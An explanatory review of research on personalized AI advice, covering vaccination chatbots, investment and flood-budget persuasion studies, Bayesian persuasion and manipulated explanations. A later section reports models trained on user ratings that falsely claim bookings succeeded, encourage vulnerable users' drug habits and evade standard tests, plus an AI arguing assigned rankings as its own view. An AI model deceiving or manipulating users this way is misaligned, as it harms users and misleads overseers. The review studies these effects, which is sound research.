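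People may also ignore advice because they want something else. A patient who skips pills because they make her sick may have the same record of missed doses as one who forgets them. An adviser who knows only the record might choose a treatment that still works if she takes half the doses, even though she would rather have a different drug.

An adviser can sometimes avoid predicting whether someone will follow its advice by stating the condition on which the plan depends. In the sprinkler example, it could tell every grower with the same costs, "Wait until 2 a.m. if you would get up at least two times in three. Otherwise, start at dusk." This analysis is impersonal, and the adviser hides nothing about which plan is cheapest. But the grower has to judge his own reliability, and a record of whether he got up on past nights when he meant to may be a better guide than his confidence at dusk.

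## Trials of personalized against standard advice

Besides choosing a plan that a grower can carry out, an adviser might get him to follow more of its advice by making the advice sound meant for him. Whether this helps him depends on the advice. If a personal message persuades ten more growers to run their sprinklers tonight, uptake rises whatever the forecast, but decision quality rises only if frost is likely enough to justify the cost.

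Most trials of personalized advice measure whether people move towards a recommendation, because it is much harder to measure whether they were right to do so.

### Tailored leaflets

Health researchers tested personalized advice long before language models existed. In a typical scheme, people fill in a questionnaire and a computer uses their answers to choose the text of their leaflet. A smoker who worries about gaining weight might get a paragraph on weight, and a smoker who has already tried to stop might get one on relapse.

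*Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials, with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between getting tailored material and changing one's health behaviour was 0.074. If half the readers changed their behaviour, that would mean about 54% of those with tailored material did so, compared with 46% of the others. The effect is small, but leaflets are cheap and can reach millions of people. Its size depended on what researchers compared the tailored material with and how long they followed the readers.

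People who receive a tailored leaflet may respond to the information in it rather than to the tailoring, so it matters what the leaflet is compared with. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* reports two comparisons separately. Tailored messages raised physical activity by 0.29 standard deviations in ten studies that compared them with no message, and by 0.16 in nine studies that compared them with general health messages. The two figures come from different studies, but they suggest that nearly half of the apparent benefit of tailoring comes from sending people any message.

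Matching a message to people's motives may have a larger effect. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 702 experiments on messages that appealed to the goals, needs or values of their audience, and found an average correlation of 0.20 between matching and persuasion. But persuasion included changes in attitude, and people can change their attitude to exercise without exercising more.

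### Chatbots against vaccination leaflets

A chatbot can respond to objections that a leaflet didn't anticipate, so it should have an advantage over print. Several trials have tested this with parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. The vaccine prevents about 90% of these cancers. Most parents want to protect their children's health, so moving towards vaccination is probably a better decision for them, and uptake is a fair measure of decision quality here.

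Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to one of four groups. One group got no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 to 700 words of their own government's material on the vaccine. The other two groups spent at least three minutes talking to GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and information on each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated the child. GPT-4o wrote in its usual style for one group and kept to three conversational sentences at a time for the other.

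Parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year. The average rating before the trial was 27. The table shows how much higher each group's ratings then were than those of the group with no message, in standard deviations.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government text | 0.53 | Significantly higher | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
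| Chatbot, conversational style | 0.33 | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

No group reported more vaccinations than the group with no message at either follow-up. Parents found the chatbot in its usual style more empathetic than the government text and spent 69 seconds longer with it, but it was no more effective.

The trial was too small to settle how the groups compared after 45 days. In the chatbot groups, 72 parents started the session but did not finish it, compared with nine in the text group. Parents who dropped out of the trial were initially slightly more hesitant about vaccines. Sehgal and colleagues adjusted statistically for missing answers, but any remaining error probably favours the chatbots.

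A larger trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, recruited 7,368 Americans in October 2025 who either had unvaccinated children or had no children yet. Some talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to persuade them to vaccinate, others read a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a control group chatted with the AI about something else. Compared with the control group, the persuasive conversation raised people's intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points out of 100, and the brochure raised it by 8.0. For daughters, the gains were 7.7 and 5.5. The differences between the persuasive conversation and the brochure were not statistically significant.

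The conversation was more likely than the brochure to produce very large changes, of over 30 points. The researchers noticed this only after the trial, so it needs confirming, but we would expect it if a chatbot mainly helps the few parents whose particular worry the brochure leaves out. The researchers also had another AI model check all 15,559 of the chatbot's factual claims, and it judged 0.4% medically inaccurate.

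The best evidence that a chatbot can change behaviour comes from a trial in China. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave parents in 90 school classes two weeks' access to a chatbot, while parents in another 90 got only the usual local promotion. By the end, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had already had a daughter vaccinated.

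Willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and the chatbot group became no more willing than the other. But 49% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others, and they knew more about HPV afterwards. Besides safety, they often asked the chatbot about cost, eligibility, scheduling and where to find the vaccine. About three-quarters of parents were already willing at the start, so the chatbot may have worked mainly by helping willing parents with the practical steps. That would also explain the opposite result in Sehgal and colleagues' trial, where a chatbot spent a few minutes trying to persuade reluctant parents and strengthened their intentions but did not increase vaccinations.

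None of the three trials isolates personalization. A chatbot differs from a leaflet in length, tone and whether people can ask questions, as well as in what information it has about them. Hou and colleagues did not give the other parents a leaflet of similar quality, so better information, rather than conversation, could explain their result. To measure the effect of information about the person, researchers have to give it to the same AI in some conversations and withhold it in others.

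### Arguing for an arbitrary ranking

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) compared personalized with standard investment advice. In the study, 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market saw real figures for three pharmaceutical companies, labelled A, B and C, along with one argument for investing in each company and one against. Participants ranked the companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again.

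No ranking was correct, because the researchers had chosen companies that were about equally attractive. Participants' first rankings included all six possible orders. Before each conversation, the researchers assigned the AI one of the six in rotation, and the AI argued for it as its own judgement. Participants did not learn until the end of the study that the AI's ranking had been assigned.

The AI always went through the same six steps. It announced its ranking, supported its first choice, compared the first company with the second and the second with the third, restated its criteria, and summed up. It could use only the evidence that the participant had already seen, and it regularly reminded people that the decision was theirs. The researchers varied two things independently:

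- **Style.** The AI either wrote flatly or matched its manner to the participant's answers on a personality test. It would use exclamation marks and emojis with an extravert, for example.
- **Context.** The AI either had no profile of the participant or knew their age, gender, ethnicity, education, job, location, income, household and values. With a profile, it had to connect every reply to some fact about the person's life. Income and household set what was at stake in one comparison, while age and location set the time horizon in another.

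Adapting the arguments to people's circumstances raised the proportion who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Each group had 60 people.

| | Flat style | Matched style |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Arguments adapted to circumstances | 55.0% | 63.3% |

Matching the style also seems to have led more people to change their rankings, but the effect was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. It did not increase uptake either. Rahman and colleagues measured how far each ranking was from the AI's by adding up how many places each company was out of position, on a scale from 0 to 4. People who heard a matched style moved 1.22 closer to the AI's ranking on average, and people who heard a flat style moved 1.25. Those who heard arguments adapted to their circumstances moved 1.48 closer, compared with 0.98 for the rest. That difference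 of 0.5 is equivalent to one more person in four swapping two neighbouring companies.

Participants' ratings of the AI did not change detectably when it used their circumstances. They rated the quality of its answers, whether its ranking was right, its intelligence, its likeability, two kinds of trust, and whether they would use it again. They did notice that the AI had influenced them, and rated that influence at 5.20 out of 7 when it used their circumstances and 4.46 when it did not. Those who had disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards it, although they were also the least likely to think it was right.

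The study measures uptake of the advice and does not show whether the advice benefited anyone. For every participant who heard that A was the best company and C the worst, another heard the opposite from the same AI. The AI might tell a cautious saver near retirement that company A suited someone in her position, and tell a similar saver the same about company C. It would have connected any ranking it had to defend to the saver's life, so the connection was no evidence that the ranking suited either saver.

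The effect was probably large partly because the choice was close, and someone who barely prefers one company to another needs little reason to swap them. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. During the conversation, the gap between their ratings of the AI's first and last choices shifted by about 27 points in favour of the first. Personal arguments affected neither this shift nor participants' confidence in their rankings.

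### When personal details do not help

Personal details can also make advice less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to read a recommendation from experts and say whether they approved the budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. Participants then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

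The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. For half of the participants, it explained the arguments through analogies with the person's job, studies or hobbies, and said that it was doing so. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version praised participants' questions and used emojis. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by how much participants' confidence in the experts fell, on a scale from 0 to 100.

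The neutral assistant without analogies was the most persuasive. Adding analogies or warmth alone reduced its effect by about 7 points, while adding both left it about as persuasive as before. The analogies lengthened answers by about 21 words without adding anything about the flood barrier, which may have weakened the arguments. When the researchers allowed for length and ease of reading, the separate effects of analogies and warmth were no longer significant.

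These differences did not carry over to decisions. Among people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they had talked to. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it approved it afterward. An assistant can therefore greatly influence people without using personal details. As with the stocks, there was no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether people were right to abandon the experts.

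The two experiments used personal information differently, which may explain why their results differ. An investor's age and income affect how much risk she should take, whereas a person's interest in cooking has no bearing on how much a city should spend on flood barriers, even if a comparison with a kitchen makes the problem easier to picture. No experiment has directly compared details that bear on the decision with details that only make the advice clearer or friendlier.

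People may also be put off by an adviser that appears to know them too soon. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, another's had notes on the previous days' conversations, and a control group's remembered nothing.

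After the first day, both personalized groups reported less willingness to take the AI's advice than the control group, by 0.41 standard deviations with the questionnaire and 0.35 with the notes. Willingness then rose in every group, and by the fifth day the questionnaire group had closed roughly half of its gap with the control group. But on the first day the AI with notes had no notes to use yet, only instructions on how to personalize its answers, so those instructions may have put people off, rather than the AI's knowledge of them.

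Personalization made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the AI or how competent and useful they found it. These ratings rose from day to day in all three groups. In a week-long trial of a personalized adviser with no control group, this effect of familiarity would have looked like an effect of personalization.

The study also included a task with right and wrong answers. On the last day, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered ideas, some of them impossible. Participants believed that their pay depended partly on giving plausible answers. The personalized groups accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the control group, and the group whose AI kept notes accepted slightly more of the plausible ones. That would be a small improvement in decision quality, but Akbulut and colleagues examined many outcomes, so it may be due to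 chance. Knowing the person also would not help with this task.

### Advice that people like

An adviser can also be popular without having any effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity that fights malaria. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

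| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of the differences was significant. But people rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. The AI also wrote eight times as much and gave reasons for its recommendations more often.

One explanation is that the AI adapted to the person instead of changing their mind. When the researchers asked the AI directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

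The model had no profile of anyone, but people told it what they had in mind, and it used that to give advice closer to what they already wanted. Such advice may be right for a donation, where the person's own values should decide, but not for a choice that depends on facts the person is mistaken about.

Maier and colleagues found that people rated the advice highly but did not change their behaviour, while in the trial by Rahman and colleagues the advice changed behaviour without receiving higher ratings. A company therefore cannot use ratings to tell how much its advice influences users, let alone whether it helps them.

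### Does following the advice make people better off?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes and were later followed up in their daily lives. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. For half of those who discussed a problem, GPT-4o had their personal details and their answers to questionnaires on mood and well-being and to questions about the problem itself.

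Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of people whose AI had this information said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose AI did not, a difference of about one person in 25. The AI did not give more advice when it had the information, so the difference did not arise because people had more suggestions to choose from. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed advice about their hobbies.

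All these figures rely on what people remembered and were willing to report. Some may have thought the researchers hoped they had followed the advice, and so said they had. But this would probably inflate the figures for both kinds of AI, so it is less likely to explain the difference between them.

People also seemed to make little distinction between trivial and serious advice. More than 60% said they had followed recommendations that an AI grader classed as high-stakes. Following such recommendations would be dangerous if they were bad, but the researchers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and their software blocked those before anyone saw them.

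Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as depression, anxiety and life satisfaction, into one measure of well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up this difference had disappeared. People whose AI had their personal information were then doing slightly better than those whose AI did not, but no better than those who had discussed hobbies. The researchers think the information more likely offset some of the discomfort of discussing a problem than improved people's lives.

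Participants who followed the AI's advice reported greater well-being than those who did not, but this was just as true in the control group. People who are ready to make changes may both follow more advice and feel better regardless of the advice.

General well-being is also a crude measure of how well people make decisions. A person might take good advice about a pension or a difficult colleague and feel no happier three weeks later. The trial shows that personal advice did not improve general well-being in that time, but it cannot show whether people handled the particular problem better than they would have alone.

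### The missing comparison

The effect of giving the same AI more information about people has ranged from a large increase in uptake to a decrease. The 24-percentage-point increase for the stocks came when the choice was close, the AI had instructions to persuade, and uptake was measured minutes later. The 4-point increase in the UK trial came from advice on people's real problems and was still present after two to three weeks. The UK result is probably the better guide to what an ordinary adviser could expect, and it is close to the small effect of tailored leaflets. But people in that trial had only one conversation, and the AI had only their questionnaire answers, so a system with months of history might do better.

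In all these experiments, the AI without a profile still learned about people from what they told it. In the stock experiment, it had each person's first ranking and their reasons for it, so it could address their objections. The trials therefore measure the effect of adding a profile to a conversation, which is smaller than the effect of everything the AI knows about the person. The vaccination trials used impersonal text, but they also changed everything else about the advice.

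None of the trials both isolated the effect of personalization and measured decision quality well. Buçinca and colleagues scored people's exercise choices against correct answers, but their system predicted the same mistake for everyone. Experiments on political persuasion don't do both either, because they too measure movement towards a position chosen in advance.

A trial with fruit growers could supply what is missing. The researchers would first record each grower's costs and tolerance for risk, so that they could work out his best choice at any forecast. They would then divide the growers among four kinds of advice based on the same forecasts:

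- a standard bulletin;
- a bulletin rewritten to correct the mistakes that growers commonly make;
- an explanation based on what this grower believes and wants;
- an explanation that looks equally personal but relies on another grower's profile.

Comparing the last two would show whether an effect comes from knowing the person or only from appearing to. The recommendation would also have to be wrong on some nights. Personal explanations would have improved decisions if they led more growers to run their sprinklers only on nights when protection was worth the money. If they did so on other nights too, they would only have raised uptake. The trial would also have to run for a whole season, since a persuasive message may lose its advantage within weeks.

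## How the same user model can steer people

A company that rents out frost equipment gains whenever growers protect their orchards, even on nights when protection wastes their money. If the company knows how high the risk of frost must be before a grower will act, it can, without lying, design a warning that he is right to follow but that leaves him no better off than if he had received no warning.

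### A warning designed to sell

Suppose frost comes on 10% of nights and the company knows in advance which ones. Protection still costs the grower 2,000 a night, now paid mostly to the company, and an unprotected frost costs him 10,000, so he will buy protection only if he thinks the chance of frost is at least 20%. Without advice, he puts the chance at 10% every night, does nothing, and loses an average of 1,000 a night.

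If the company warned him only before a frost, he would hire the equipment on 10% of nights. Instead it warns him before every frost and on four-ninths of the other nights. In 100 nights he hears 10 true warnings and 40 false alarms. A warning therefore means a 20% chance of frost, which is enough for him to hire the equipment.

| What the company does | Nights on which he protects | His average nightly cost |
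|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0% | 1,000 |
| Warns only before a frost | 10% | 200 |
| Warns before every frost and on 4/9 of other nights | 50% | 1,000 |

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out the general theory of such schemes. In its example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who chooses what to investigate, and must report the result honestly, can get 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

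For the frost company, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. The grower's beliefs after the different messages must average out to the belief he started with. Here he believes 20% on half of the nights and 0% on the other half, which averages 10%. This is the only limit that rational updating imposes, and some rule for sending messages can produce any set of beliefs that respects it.
2. The company earns its fee only when his belief is at least 20%.
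3. Since his beliefs average 10%, they can reach 20% on at most half of the nights.

The company's best scheme leaves the grower certain there will be no frost when he hears nothing, and indifferent between acting and not acting when he hears a warning. If warnings were more reliable than he needs in order to act, the company could add more false alarms and he would still act.

The scheme works only if the company commits to its rule and the grower knows the rule. If the company could decide each evening what to say, it would warn him every night, and he would learn to ignore the warnings. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that an indifferent person does what the adviser prefers, but slightly fewer false alarms would make the grower prefer to act.

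The company also has to know the grower's threshold. If protection actually costs him 2,500, his threshold is 25%, so he ignores any warning that implies a 20% chance of frost, and the company earns nothing. Had the company known this, it could have limited false alarms to a third of frost-free nights, and he would have protected his crop on 40% of all nights.

The company's uncertainty about the threshold can even benefit the grower. Suppose the company thinks 20% and 25% are equally likely. With warnings designed for 20%, it would sell protection on half of nights if his threshold is 20% and on none if it is 25%, which averages 25% of nights. With warnings designed for 25%, it would sell protection on 40% of nights in either case, so it chooses those. A grower whose threshold is 20% then pays 800 a night instead of the 1,000 he would pay if the company knew his threshold.

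If an adviser wanted to keep the grower's costs down, the same calculation would show that it should tell him everything. It would not need to know his threshold, because by Blackwell's theorem full information is best for every rational decision-maker. So in this model, only the adviser with something to sell needs to know the person. But the model assumes that the grower updates his beliefs perfectly. If he misreads figures or gives advice too little weight, a well-meaning adviser would also benefit from a model of him.

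### One formula for two aims

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, study a person who averages the advice with their own first estimate. If that estimate is m, and the person gives the advice r times as much weight as m, an adviser who wants them to end up at a target T should say

T + (T − m) / r

Suppose the grower expects a low of 0 °C tonight, the true low will be −2 °C, and he gives the adviser's word the same weight as his own estimate, so r is 1. If the adviser says −2, he will settle on −1. If the adviser says −4, he will settle on −2, which is correct. A company that wants him to believe −4, so that he hires a second machine, would need to say −8. It would use the same formula and the same knowledge of the grower as an adviser who wants him to reach the correct figure. Liu and Sinchaisri note that the target may be the truth or the adviser's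 own objective.

A second opinion can make it harder for either adviser to get the intended result. If the grower always asks a chatbot as well, and the adviser can predict its answer, the adviser can exaggerate further to cancel it out. If the grower asks it only sometimes, no single figure gives the intended result both when he asks and when he doesn't. The remaining error is largest when the chance that he asks is intermediate, and it grows with his trust in the chatbot.

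The researchers also ran a forecasting game with 69 people. In rounds with advice from two AI sources, people gave their own first guess about a third of the weight in their final forecast. When one source shifted its figure to offset the other's error, final forecasts were closer to the truth on average than with unadjusted advice. The offset ignored people's first guesses, and some error remained. The shifted figure was not the source's honest estimate, but its purpose was to make people's forecasts more accurate.

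### Explanations chosen for their effect

An adviser can also keep the same recommendation and change the reasons it gives. In Li and Yin (2024), *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased, or whether it was toxic. They saw an AI's answer and an explanation of how much each feature of the case contributed to that answer.

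Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 42 to 80 people on each task and trained a model to predict those decisions from the case, the AI's answer and the explanation. The model was right between 65% and 79% of the time. They then used it to find explanations that would push people towards a target decision. An explanation had to support the AI's answer overall, but did not have to reflect how the AI had reached it.

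New participants saw these explanations or ordinary ones. The researchers tried two targets.

| Target | Result compared with ordinary explanations |
|---|---|
| The best combined estimate from people and AI | Accuracy rose significantly for income, reoffending and political bias, but not for toxicity |
| Decisions biased against one group, such as women or Black defendants | Decisions became significantly less fair on three tasks; on toxicity the change was only marginally significant |

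Li and Yin measured unfairness by the gap between two groups' error rates. The significant gap was in false positives for income and reoffending, but in false negatives for political bias. People already judged toxicity correctly more than 80% of the time, which may be why better-chosen explanations did not help there.

Participants rated altered and ordinary explanations about equally for transparency, usefulness and trust, whichever target the researchers used. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. That is a reasonable inference, although participants could have had doubts that the ratings did not capture.

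A few dozen other people's decisions were enough to build the population-level model, so withholding personal profiles from an AI system would not have prevented either result. The helpful explanations were also no more faithful to the AI's reasoning than the harmful ones, so both misled readers who wanted to know why the AI had given its answer.

### Overstated confidence

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) describes an adviser that distorted its stated confidence. People judged paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments and incomes, first alone and then with advice that was presented as an AI's but was really the average answer of earlier participants. They changed their answers only about half of the time, although the advice was right in 78% to 90% of cases and they were right in 64% to 73%.

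The researchers trained a model of these reactions and used it to choose how confident the advice should look. The adjusted advice always favoured the same answer as before, but even weak preferences were presented with considerable confidence. New participants in the United States made more accurate final judgements with the adjusted advice than with the calibrated advice. With the same adjustment in the United Kingdom, accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities.

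The advice was more accurate than the people it advised, so almost anything that made them rely on it more would have helped. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the benefit fell from 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time to 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time. The researchers did not test what happens once people learn how often such confident advice is wrong. They accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

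By contrast, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that people made worse decisions when an AI overstated or understated its confidence, because they followed it when they shouldn't have or ignored it when it was right. One likely reason for the difference is that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their distortion to how people had reacted, and there is no particular reason to expect overconfidence to help without that fitting.

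### Altered instruments

*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) describes an assistant that distorted what each person saw to correct for how that person misread it. Twelve people played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft upright, and they tended to react too late to small tilts. The assistant watched each person play, estimated how they misread the tilt indicator, and then turned the indicator further than the craft had tilted. The paper describes the aim as to "trick" people into the correct belief.

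Players kept the craft significantly more level with the altered indicator. Everyone played without help first, so practice may explain part of the gain, but performance improved sharply when the assistance began.

The assistant needed to know what a player had been trying to do in earlier rounds to build its model of them, but it didn't need to know the player's goal after that. It used the distortion only to give the player a true picture of the situation, and left the choice of action to them. This limit is important, but nothing in the method enforces it. Someone could use the same model of a player's misreadings to make a tilting craft look level.

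In another of the four tasks, the assistant helped people by choosing which true information to give them. People had to find their way around a simulated building from descriptions of nearby objects, some of which were missing from their maps. The assistant learned to mention only objects that were on the map and stood in one place, and people reached their goals faster. For this task, the researchers pooled data from several participants, whose maps all had the same gaps.

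### Should the adviser say "60%"?

The grower who halves every risk he hears has the same kind of problem as the players. When the chance of frost is 30%, telling him 60% gets him to run his sprinklers and saves him 1,000 on average. The table shows how doubled figures affect him and a reader with the same costs who takes the figures literally. For both, protection saves money on average when the chance of frost is above 20%.

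| True chance | Stated chance | The man who halves | The literal reader | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Does nothing | Does nothing | Do nothing |
| 15% | 30% | Does nothing | Protects | Do nothing |
| 30% | 60% | Protects | Protects | Protect |

On the 15% night, the literal reader spends 2,000 to avoid an average loss of 1,500. The neighbour whose protection costs 4,000 does worse if he overhears "60%" on the 30% night, because he spends 4,000 to avoid an average loss of 3,000.

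The adviser may also be wrong about the grower, who may read risks correctly but care less about losing his crop. Suppose the crop is worth only 5,000 to him. On the 30% night he is right to leave the sprinklers off, since his average loss without protection is 1,500 and protection costs 2,000. If the adviser tells him the risk is 60%, he spends 500 more than the protection is worth to him. He also cannot catch the mistake, because he does not know that the adviser changed the figure.

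Even when the adviser is right, the doubled figure works only while the grower keeps his habit. If a friend teaches him to take forecasts literally, he will start protecting his crop on nights when the true chance is only 15%. The adviser could instead tell him, truthfully, that at his costs the sprinklers are worth running tonight. The grower would not have to interpret a percentage, and the adviser would need to know only the costs he had stated. The grower might still ignore the advice, but hearing it would not leave him worse off.

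### False and selective explanations

In model reconciliation, the system may normally correct people only with facts from its own model. Chakraborti and colleagues noted that dropping this rule would allow "white lies". In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people what they thought of such lies.

The participants imagined searching a building after an earthquake. A teammate with an old map asks why they are taking a roundabout route. The true answer is that rubble blocks several places, and the teammate would need to hear about all of them. It would be shorter to say that a certain door is blocked, and this would satisfy the teammate at once, but it is false.

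People were sharply divided over misleading a teammate for the good of the team. The false explanation was among the more acceptable cases, especially when the teammate was a robot, in which case about 60% approved. Support fell when the teammate would later find out, unless the teammate was a robot. People were much happier with a true explanation that the speaker had not used in planning, and only 15% objected to it when the teammate was human. These were opinions about an imaginary rescue in which both teammates wanted the same thing, so they are weak evidence about advice from a company with something to sell.

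An adviser can steer someone even if every correction is true. In the earlier example, correcting only the chance of frost led the grower to light his useless smoky fires, which cost him more than doing nothing. An adviser who didn't know that the grower believed fires worked might do this by accident, but a fuel merchant who did know could do it on purpose, without saying anything false, by running the same search with getting him to light fires as the goal.

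*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that even minimal explanations meant to help could count as lies by omission, because they may rely on the person's remaining false beliefs. Leaving a wrong price uncorrected is harmless if it does not affect the person's choice. The merchant's omission matters because the grower would choose differently if he knew about the fires.

### Manipulation that nobody designed

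In all these cases somebody chose the target, but an AI system can also come to manipulate people because its training rewards the results. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

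One group of simulated users asked the model to book travel, but the booking tool failed. The users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. It didn't need to know anything about a particular user to do this, because none of them could see the error.

Another group discussed personal problems, such as the temptation to take drugs. Some approved of encouragement to do what they wanted, while others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% wanted encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers had described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without that description. It developed an implicit user model because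 that earned better ratings, though nobody had given it one or told it to look for vulnerable people.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the resulting models scored the same as the original. A test that includes no cues that the user is vulnerable is unlikely to find behaviour that appears only with those cues.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

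The models' written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of the models' goals. But a company could read it and find mostly kind intentions.

Williams and colleagues simulated all of the users and chose settings where they expected trouble. But they cite a study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, in which training on human approval led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. Training on users' own ratings carries an additional risk because a model often knows a good deal about the user and could exploit that person's particular weaknesses. It usually knows nothing about a paid evaluator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that evaluators share.

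Five months later, OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o showed that the pressure exists in a real product, although the flattery was widespread and easy to see, unlike the targeted behaviour in the experiment. More recently, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites experiments by Shen and others in which AI agents with a hidden incentive measurably changed people's beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. These experiments show that real people are susceptible, but not that training on ratings would create such an agent, because the agents had the incentive from the start.

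### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers and lawyers define manipulation in several ways, and whether the examples above count as manipulation depends on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four criteria used in definitions: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Other definitions include whether the influence exploits a weakness in the person's reasoning.

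| Example | Covert? | Exploits an error? | Person worse off than without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost warnings designed to sell equipment | No | No | No |
| "60%" said to the man who halves risks | Yes | Yes | No, better off |
| Explanations altered to bias decisions | Yes | Yes | Mainly harms the people being judged |
| Correcting only the chance of frost, to sell fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encouraging a dependent user's harmful habit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

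*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits their vulnerabilities. By that definition, every example except the first is manipulation, including the kind lie. The paper's main objection is that manipulation undermines people's control over their own choices, so saving the grower 1,000 would not excuse it. If manipulation had to leave the person worse off, the kind lie would not count, and the biased explanations would count only if the definition also covered harm to others.

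Harm also depends on what the advice is compared with. The equipment company's warnings cost the grower nothing compared with silence, but 800 a night compared with full information. Carroll and colleagues describe the same difficulty with recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online. To decide whether a system has changed someone for the worse, we have to say what they would have been like without it, and people with different politics or values will disagree about which changes are harmful.

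Covertness is easier to apply, and Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that people can recognize a guilt trip and still give in to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists other tactics that can be open, such as constant nagging and threats to withdraw a friendship.

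A definition of manipulation can't require falsehood either, because people can manipulate others with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane and tells them about real recent crashes. The fuel merchant does much the same when he tells the grower the true chance of frost.

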